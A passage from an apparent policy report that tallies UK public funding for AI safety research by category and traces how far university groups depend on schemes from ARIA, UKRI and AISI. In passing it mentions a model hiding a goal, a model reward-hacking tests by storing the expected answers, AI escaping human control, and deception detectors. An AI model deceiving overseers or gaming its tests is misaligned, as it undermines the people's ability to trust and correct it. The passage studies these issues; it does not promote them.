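| Security | Stop people from attacking an AI system or using one to attack others |
| Systemic safety | Help an institution cope when the AI it uses fails or is misused |
| Responsible AI | Make the use of AI fairer, more accountable or more acceptable to those it affects |

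Control research does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The tally counts it as alignment, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made it one of the two challenges that projects in its Alignment Project could address.

### Three hard cases

A proof that a neural network will keep an electricity grid within its frequency limits is assurance, because it checks the network against limits that engineers chose in advance. It does not cover what the network would do outside those limits. A proof that a training method almost never produces a controller that tampers with its own frequency sensor would be alignment research, because it would let researchers predict what the system will learn to do.

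Results of the second type are much harder to get. Resolution, a new alignment non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants to prove that long enough training on enough data makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely. Mathematicians have such guarantees for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to make assumptions about the training process, and its proofs may not strictly apply to real models.

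Studies of deception usually count as alignment research. For example, researchers might train a model to hide a goal and then look for traces of the goal in its internal calculations. But a hospital checking whether a finished product misleads patients in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations is doing assurance, and a study of criminals who use a model to deceive pensioners is security research.

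The third case is a firewall with a mathematical proof that it blocks unauthorised messages. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that this was his leading idea for demonstrating Safeguarded AI's tools. Power grids and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet, which exposes them to attack.

The firewall is better classed as security than as control research. It could stop a misaligned AI system, but it would work the same way against a human criminal and would provide no information about an AI system's aims.

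### The tally

The table puts each scheme in one category by its main purpose, since few funders publish a breakdown by project.

| Scheme | Category | Announced | Reached UK universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | Assurance | £33m | Probably most |
| Two doctoral centres and five Turing AI Fellowships | Assurance | About £25m | Nearly all |
| Safeguarded AI, except cybersecurity | Assurance | £37m | At least £6.7m |
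| ARIA seed grants | Assurance | £5m | £1.6m |
| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Security | £22m | Unknown |
| Scaling Trust | Security | £50m | Unknown |
| Responsible AI UK | Responsible AI | £35m | Probably most |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Systemic safety | £4m | At most £3.4m |
| Challenge Fund | Mixed | £5m | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | Alignment | £27m | Unknown |

The £25 million is an estimate based on average awards of £7 million per doctoral centre and £2.2 million per fellowship. One assumption in the table is that ARIA's £22 million for cybersecurity came out of the £59 million it originally gave Safeguarded AI. The totals below divide the Challenge Fund's money equally between its four priorities, two of which are counted as alignment.

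| Category | Total | Share | Share if ARIA's work on proofs counts as alignment | Share if its cybersecurity proofs count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | £100m | 41% | 24% | 24% |
| Security | £73m | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Responsible AI | £35m | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Alignment, including control | £30m | 12% | 29% | 38% |
| Systemic safety | £5m | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Alignment's share can therefore triple with no change in spending. Excluding schemes that began before 2023 raises the share only slightly, to 15 per cent.

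The share falls to about 7 per cent if only British public money counts, even if British public bodies provided £14.5 million of the Alignment Project's funding, which is probably near the most they could have provided.

The share that reached British universities is the hardest to estimate. If universities received all the UKRI money in the table, they have had about £105 million from the schemes with known figures, none of it from the Alignment Project, the one scheme devoted to alignment. If they also won a third of that project's money, or £9 million, alignment would make up 8 per cent of their total, and if they won half, still only 11 per cent.

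### Do proofs serve alignment?

Two of the Alignment Project's advisers think mathematical guarantees are the right approach to alignment. On the project's website, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln says such guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Shafi Goldwasser calls them fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attackers.

Training creates optimisation pressure by repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. This tends to exploit any gap between the score and what the developers want. For example, a model rewarded for programs that pass 1,000 tests might learn to write programs that store the 1,000 expected answers. These would pass the tests but fail on new data. A proof that a program is correct has to cover every possible input, so storing those answers would not be enough.

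Dalrymple likewise expected AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train models, and said that a small, trusted proof checker would be harder to fool than a set of tests. Ammann also wants the tools to help people supervise AI research that moves far faster than they are used to. This problem, called scalable oversight, has been part of alignment research for about a decade. Some of the £37 million in the assurance row therefore supports alignment directly.

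A model that writes provably correct programs may still have harmful aims, and the proof of a program does not limit what the model does next. Ammann intends to monitor whether other people's alignment methods keep working as AI improves, but this is not one of the programme's technical areas.

Safeguarded AI could more reasonably be counted as alignment research before it moved from AI controllers to other software. Alignment's share is therefore slightly above 12 per cent, but far below 38 per cent.

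### Signs that security is gaining

ARIA's move to cybersecurity is the clearest case of a funder choosing security. One reason Dalrymple gave for the move was better oversight of AI systems that do research. The other was speed, because he expected AI to change society sooner and researchers get results faster in information technology than in fields such as energy.

A funder that wants quick results has less reason to support alignment research than security work. A security team can attack a firewall and know within a week whether it held, but an alignment researcher may need years to find out whether a training method still works on much more capable models, some of which do not exist yet.

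ARIA has also changed how it presents the programme. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 placed it in the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI", but ARIA now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", next to Scaling Trust.

As ministers intended, most of AISI's Systemic Safety Grants did not fund research on the models themselves. Only one of the 20 projects clearly meets the rule for alignment: Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's Oxford study of how AI should make hard choices. AISI's summary of the awards, *Strengthening AI resilience*, says research of this type should lead to "safer and more aligned choices".

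Three more projects, on how AI agents cooperate or compete, might also count as alignment research. At £200,000 per project, between £200,000 and £800,000 of the £4 million would go to alignment.

Ministers committed far more to security in October 2026. HM Treasury's package included an extra £120 million for AISI, some of which could pay for alignment research, and £295 million for defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. The £295 million is almost 11 times the size of the Alignment Project. Little of it may reach universities, but it indicates which risks ministers find easiest to justify spending money on.

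In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, offers a reason for the difference. Developers already agree on many details of how people might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have defences that AISI can try to break. They disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control. No developer had defences against this when AISI began its control research, so researchers had to simulate them before they could attack them. Irving considers alignment "subtler still".

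A government can therefore support security research without first settling a scientific argument. This is sensible for present dangers, but a poor way to prepare for one that may not become obvious until little time is left to study it.

### AISI's alignment money and staff

AISI's grants moved towards alignment after it changed its name in February 2025, which suggests that the change was not a turn against alignment. Its funding went from systemic safety grants to the Challenge Fund, which named alignment as a priority, and then to the Alignment Project.

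When the Alignment Project launched in July 2025, Transformer noted that its £15 million was small beside the £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had grown to nearly half that size.

The government's reasons for supporting alignment research overlapped with its reasons for supporting assurance. When the government announced the first grants, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a lack of trust was one of the biggest barriers to using AI and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". A certificate for a medical chatbot might increase trust just as well, and sooner, so ministers who mainly want adoption could easily switch their support to assurance.

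AISI also had its own alignment researchers, who ran the fund and advised its grant holders. This was a good sign of its commitment to alignment until 2026, when Irving and several members of the team left to start Resolution with Timaeus, an alignment research group. The departures leave AISI with fewer people to argue for another alignment scheme. They are not evidence that AISI pushed alignment aside, since Irving gave family reasons for returning to California, praised AISI warmly and planned to remain an adviser.

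Resolution, the new non-profit, soon received $160 million (roughly £120 million) from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project, which Resolution's founders had run.

A large charitable grant to Resolution in Berkeley is not a good substitute for public grants in Britain, though British officials could reasonably conclude from it that alignment no longer needs their help. Resolution does most of its research itself and does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, whereas universities train such people.

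### Reactions to the new name

The best-known criticism of AISI's renaming was about fairness, not alignment. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, said he was "deeply concerned" that AISI had excluded bias from its work. He told Fortune (2025) that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. LBC reports that he also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia and the Netherlands.

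Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that AISI's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, he wrote that the new name reflected priorities AISI had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme for technical and social solutions to discrimination. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told UKAuthority that the institute had focused on security from the start.

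Hogarth's description fits much of the testing but not the first grants, which included studies of workers' skills and of AI in local government.

Other critics disagreed about what AISI should do instead. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to closer links with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, warning that advanced AI has weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argued that AISI already paid too much attention to a narrow set of risks and should have become a centre for putting AI to use.

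Only one of these reactions came close to the subject of alignment. A Fortune reporter asked Hogarth why AISI no longer focused on societal risks or on future AI getting out of control. AISI's later grants show a clearer focus on loss of control than on societal risks.

None of AISI's 20 systemic grants has bias or discrimination in its title, which gives Birtwistle's complaint some support as far as AISI is concerned. Across all the funders, however, responsible AI received slightly more money than alignment, because UKRI funded it. University researchers who study bias lost a possible funder when AISI narrowed its remit, but they still had UKRI, a larger one. That could change, as UKRI has not announced a successor to Responsible AI UK.

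### Studies of research priorities

Recent studies of the field count papers or survey experts about their priorities. None breaks down British public funding by subject, but they help show where public money might add most.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. About 14 per cent of the academic papers were on safety and reliability (438 of 3,140), compared with 20 per cent of those from companies (255 of 1,272). The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. Few were about policy or what happens after people start using a product, and almost none were about the safety of AI agents.

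On these figures, British funders were right to support research on agents and on AI in hospitals and workplaces, which companies had neglected. But the number of alignment papers from companies is a poor measure of how varied that research is. Irving used to think that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, but now calls that view "a bad take". Public money could support alternatives to the fairly narrow set of methods he believes the companies' safety teams have settled on.

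The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security classed a subject as tractable if spending $10 million on it over two years would bring substantial improvements. It recommends that governments consider funding the most promising subjects, and says governments are uniquely placed to give larger sums to important subjects where $10 million would achieve little. Its examples of the latter are all in security, such as protecting the supply chain for AI systems and controlling who can use them.

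This supports a large public budget for security, but the same reasoning applies to alignment. Irving says no single approach to alignment is very likely to work. A funder would need to support many approaches for a long time, and £27 million in a single round of grants is a small start.

### What academics proposed

Researchers proposed plenty of alignment research once a funder invited proposals. The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, compared with just over 300 for the Systemic Safety Grants. If the average Alignment Project applicant asked for as much as the average winner received, the requests totalled about £360 million, 50% more than the combined value of all the schemes in the tally.

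The success rate was about 7 per cent in both schemes, so AISI did not make alignment researchers compete harder than others. The size of the fund limited how many projects it could support, so OpenAI's contribution allowed it to support more.

The number of applications overstates how many alignment researchers were already waiting for funding, because the UK AI Security Institute invited people who "may have never considered this topic before". An economist who studies contracts, for example, might have proposed a different project if this grant had not been available. But that also means a funder can increase the supply of alignment research by advertising grants for it.

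ARIA favoured assurance directly by limiting its software and interface grants to work on mathematical guarantees. UKRI likewise chose trustworthy systems and responsible AI as the subjects of its two large programmes.

Academics had a freer choice with EPSRC's ordinary grants, because they can apply for them on any suitable subject. If few of those grants are for alignment, the cause could be a lack of proposals, sceptical reviewers or both. To settle this, EPSRC would have to publish both applications and awards by subject.

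The Challenge Fund would be a better test because its four priorities competed for the same money under the same rules. If, for example, alignment accounted for 40 of 100 applications but only five of 25 awards, its success rate would be 12.5 per cent, against 33 per cent for the other applications. AISI has not published the real figures.

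## How far British academic groups depend on this money

Most of the groups whose funding can be traced were doing similar research with public money before 2023, so the new schemes did not create them. But the schemes have paid for individual posts, many lasting only a year, and for a new doctoral centre at York. Researchers who study the safety of language models have also relied on charities.

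### What would count as dependence

When a grant ends, a professor with a permanent post still has a salary and can write another proposal, but a researcher working on the same grant on a one-year contract may have no job. A group depends on a funder if it could not quickly replace that funder's money and would lose most of its researchers without it.

A proper test of this would require knowing whom each grant employed, for how long, and what other income the group had. ARIA's registers don't include this information, but grant values can be roughly converted into researcher time. In the earlier costing example, £250,000 paid for 18 months of a researcher's time, some of the lead academic's time and a share of the university's overheads. The table applies that rate to five of ARIA's theory grants.

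| Leader | Length of grant | Researcher time it could buy | Status, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Staton, Oxford | 24 months | 49 months | Active |
| Radu Calinescu, York | 12 months | 22 months | Active |
| Alessandro Abate, Oxford | 12 months | 18 months | Active |
| Ohad Kammar, Edinburgh | 12 months | 16 months | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford | 12 months | 6 months | Closed |

At this rate, Staton could employ two researchers for two years, whereas Yoshida could employ one for six months.

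### Oxford

Yoshida's group has the clearest record of funding before ARIA. In 2008, Yoshida introduced multiparty session types, which precisely describe the messages that several programs may exchange. For example, a session type can record that a purchasing agent, a supplier and a bank must handle a quote, acceptance and payment in that order. A checking program then rejects any agent that could pay before receiving a quote.

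EPSRC was funding this research before ARIA made any AI safety grants. Yoshida held an EPSRC fellowship from October 2022 to March 2026. Oxford's *Protocols, Observabilities and Session Types* describes its aim as enforcing safety in software whose parts communicate, with trials planned in robotics, finance and healthcare. Oxford lists five other current grants, apparently all from EPSRC. It also lists partners including Google, Barclays and EDF Energy, but does not say whether the companies contributed money. A job advert from Gheri offered work in the group on the fellowship or on three of the other projects.

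ARIA's theory grant let the group add probabilities to session types. If one message in ten gets lost, for example, an agent that tries twice will fail one time in 100. An ordinary session type can allow the second attempt, and a probabilistic one could also limit how often both attempts fail. This was a new direction for an established group, which would almost certainly have survived without the grant.

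Yoshida also shared one of ARIA's applications awards with Dave Parker. The University of Oxford named Adrián Puerto Aubel and Joseph Paulus as researchers on that project too. ARIA signed both of Oxford's applications awards in February 2025 for 15 months, so this one was due to end about two months after the fellowship. If the group was short of money in summer 2026, the end of the fellowship was probably a bigger cause than that of the theory grant.

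Abate's research also builds on an established method of finding certificates for autonomous systems, according to the University of Oxford. Longterm Wiki, which collects data on AI safety grants, names Virginie Debauche and Niko Vertovec as leaders alongside Abate. A grant large enough to fund 18 months of researcher time might have paid for much of their work that year.

Staton's grant is the most likely of the three to have changed the size of a group. But the registers do not show whether Staton or Abate also had European, EPSRC or company money, so they cannot show what share of either group's income came from ARIA.

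### York

York was a centre for the safety of autonomous systems well before 2023. Calinescu led UKRI's £3 million research node on resilience, which involved five universities. RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* (2020) reports that another York team worked on both the resilience node and the £3 million node on verifiability. Calinescu also belonged to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, according to the University of York's *Resilient autonomous systems*.

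ARIA's money arrived at about the time the resilience node's funding should have run out. If the node lasted 42 months, like the one on verifiability, it ended in 2024. ARIA signed Calinescu's theory grant in August 2024 and gave York an applications award of £460,329 in January 2025. The two awards total £767,000 over about 20 months, or £38,000 a month. That is close to the roughly £36,000 a month York would have received from the node if, as leader, it had kept half of the £3 million.

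York's researchers already depended on public grants, and on these assumptions ARIA's money replaced UKRI's without adding much to it. The comparison is uncertain because York's share of the node is unknown and ARIA does not say who led the applications project.

The doctoral centre, SAINTS, is a better example of UKRI money creating something new. York already had the supervisors, but the money let it recruit and train groups of PhD students in AI safety. Their funding should also be more secure than that of a researcher on a theory grant, since a PhD usually lasts about four years. If UKRI does not renew the centre's funding, existing students should be able to finish, but York would have to find other money for new ones.

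### Edinburgh

ARIA lists Kammar's theory project as closed, which could mean that the team finished the work or that ARIA chose not to continue it.

In June 2025, three months before Kammar's grant was due to end, ARIA signed a new three-year Safeguarded AI grant with Edinburgh. If this was for Kammar's group, it gave the group more security but less money, about £94,000 a year instead of £225,000. The new amount would pay for a little over half of one researcher's time. If it was for someone else, the registers list no other new ARIA grant that could be Kammar's.

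### Cambridge and the charities

David Krueger's group at Cambridge, unlike the groups at Oxford and York, worked on alignment from the start. In February 2021 a charitable fund gave it $200,000 (about £145,000) for computing. According to the fund's grant summary, *David Krueger*, the group had fewer than two graphics processors (the chips used for AI) per member, none of them state of the art.

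The fund hoped that a professor with a safety laboratory would train a steady supply of researchers, but Krueger has since left Cambridge for the University of Montreal. CIFAR's *David Krueger* also lists a previous post as a research director at AISI. There is no evidence that Krueger left for lack of money, but the case shows how much a young group can depend on one person, a risk that a grant for computers could not remove.

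Charities have continued to pay for safety research on language models:

- Lin Li and Yarin Gal at Oxford won £274,000 from Coefficient Giving, according to University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*. They want to make models harder to manipulate into helping criminals.
- King's College London advertised a research post funded by the same charity. The researcher would look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations.

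The King's project uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to limit false alarms. Suppose a detector gives a suspicion score to each of 99 answers known to be honest, and the researchers set the alarm just above the highest score. If the next honest answer is of the same kind, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of setting off the alarm. This limit does not show how many deceptive answers the detector would catch.

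Oxford's £274,000 is more than Abate received in ARIA's theory grant. Gal has held a Turing AI Fellowship and King's hosts a UKRI doctoral centre, so neither depends wholly on charity. But if Coefficient Giving stopped funding this subject, British language-model research might suffer more than if it lost one small public scheme. AISI's Alignment Project may have reduced that risk since February 2026, but it is unclear by how much.

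### New work for existing groups

ARIA wanted established experts. It describes its theory teams as combining knowledge of mathematical modelling, probability and logic, which most university applicants could have gained only through years of earlier research.

Researchers can therefore describe old work as AI safety to win a grant, but the traced projects changed more than the name. Yoshida's team added probability to its theory, and Abate's set out to certify AI agents. Comparing a group's papers from before and after the grant would show whether its methods or the systems it studied had changed, or only the label.

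Some smaller organisations were probably more dependent. ARIA gave Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a company, £334,686 for 12 months. Most of the payments to it in ARIA's registers were between £25,000 and £30,000, about a twelfth of the grant. That project has also closed. A small company has no block grant or student fees to pay its staff while it looks for more work.

### What happened when the theory grants ended

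Nine of the 13 theory projects led by UK universities were still active in August 2026, according to ARIA. Eight of those nine had started with 12-month grants signed in 2024. The four closed projects were Kammar's, Yoshida's and the two at University College London (UCL).

ARIA sometimes continued to support universities whose projects had closed. At Edinburgh, Oxford and UCL, it signed a larger Safeguarded AI award before the closed theory grant was due to run out. The same academic is known to have benefited from both only at Oxford.

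It is less clear what the eight continuing projects received. ARIA's registers list an extension only if it adds more than half of the original value, and the registers for January to September 2025 and January to June 2026 list no extensions for these eight grants. Some teams may have received more time but no more money, or an increase too small to be listed. ARIA could also have made larger increases in the last three months of 2025, which these registers don't cover, just after most of the grants were due to end. It probably did so for the Topos Institute in America, whose theory grant had more than doubled before ARIA increased it again in May 2026.

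Birmingham received the only large extension at a UK university that the registers link to Safeguarded AI. The extension added £886,268 to a £623,522 award that ARIA made in February 2025, probably for an applications project. The two amounts add up to exactly the new total of £1,509,790. Mirco Giacobbe's theory grant is separate and was not the one extended, although the size of the original award made that seem likely.

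ARIA also signed some extensions late:

| Recipient | Original length | End date, counted from signature | Extension signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Research UK | 12 months | 19 September 2025 | 5 January 2026 |
| HASH | 15 months | 17 March 2026 | 12 April 2026 |
| Galois | 8 months | 28 March 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Birmingham | 15 months | 2 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |

The projects may have started after ARIA signed the agreements, and ARIA may have told the teams earlier that more money was coming. Even so, a university might not renew a researcher's contract on an informal promise. Topos Research UK's extension came more than three months after its grant would have ended, and a researcher could easily have taken another job by then.

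Applying elsewhere is also slow. If UKRI took its median time to decide on applicant-led research, the leader of a 12-month project would have to apply by the middle of the sixth month to expect an answer before the money ran out, when the team might have few results to show. Most of the theory grants were due to end in 2025–26, when UKRI made unusually few awards.

In ARIA's *Annual report and accounts 2025 26*, the chair calls redirecting funds when things don't work out "the essence of good stewardship of public money". This is a reasonable way to fund high-risk research, but it puts much of the risk on researchers with temporary contracts. ARIA could reduce that risk by deciding on extensions three months before a grant ends.

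### Researchers who leave

There is no good public count of how many safety researchers have left British universities for AISI or AI companies. Krueger worked at both Cambridge and AISI. Shahar Avin also went from Cambridge to AISI, but on secondment, meaning the university remains the employer and the person can return.

ARIA also takes university staff on secondment. Its registers record payments to Cambridge and Newcastle for these staff. It had five secondees in July 2026 but does not say what subjects they work on.

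AISI's recruitment could matter as much to universities as its grants. At the rate used for the five theory grants, all 13 of ARIA's university theory grants would have paid for about 22 years of researcher time. If 22 of AISI's 100 or more technical experts had come from British universities, the universities would have lost that much researcher time in one year.

These researchers would still be working on AI safety in Britain. The main loss would be teaching and supervision, because AISI does not award PhDs. AISI can also lose people, as it did when Geoffrey Irving left.

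Moves to companies are even harder to trace. A grant register does not show when a researcher resigns, and a project can stay active after its best researcher has left. Universities could show both kinds of move by reporting where the staff on each public grant went next, as many already do for their graduates.
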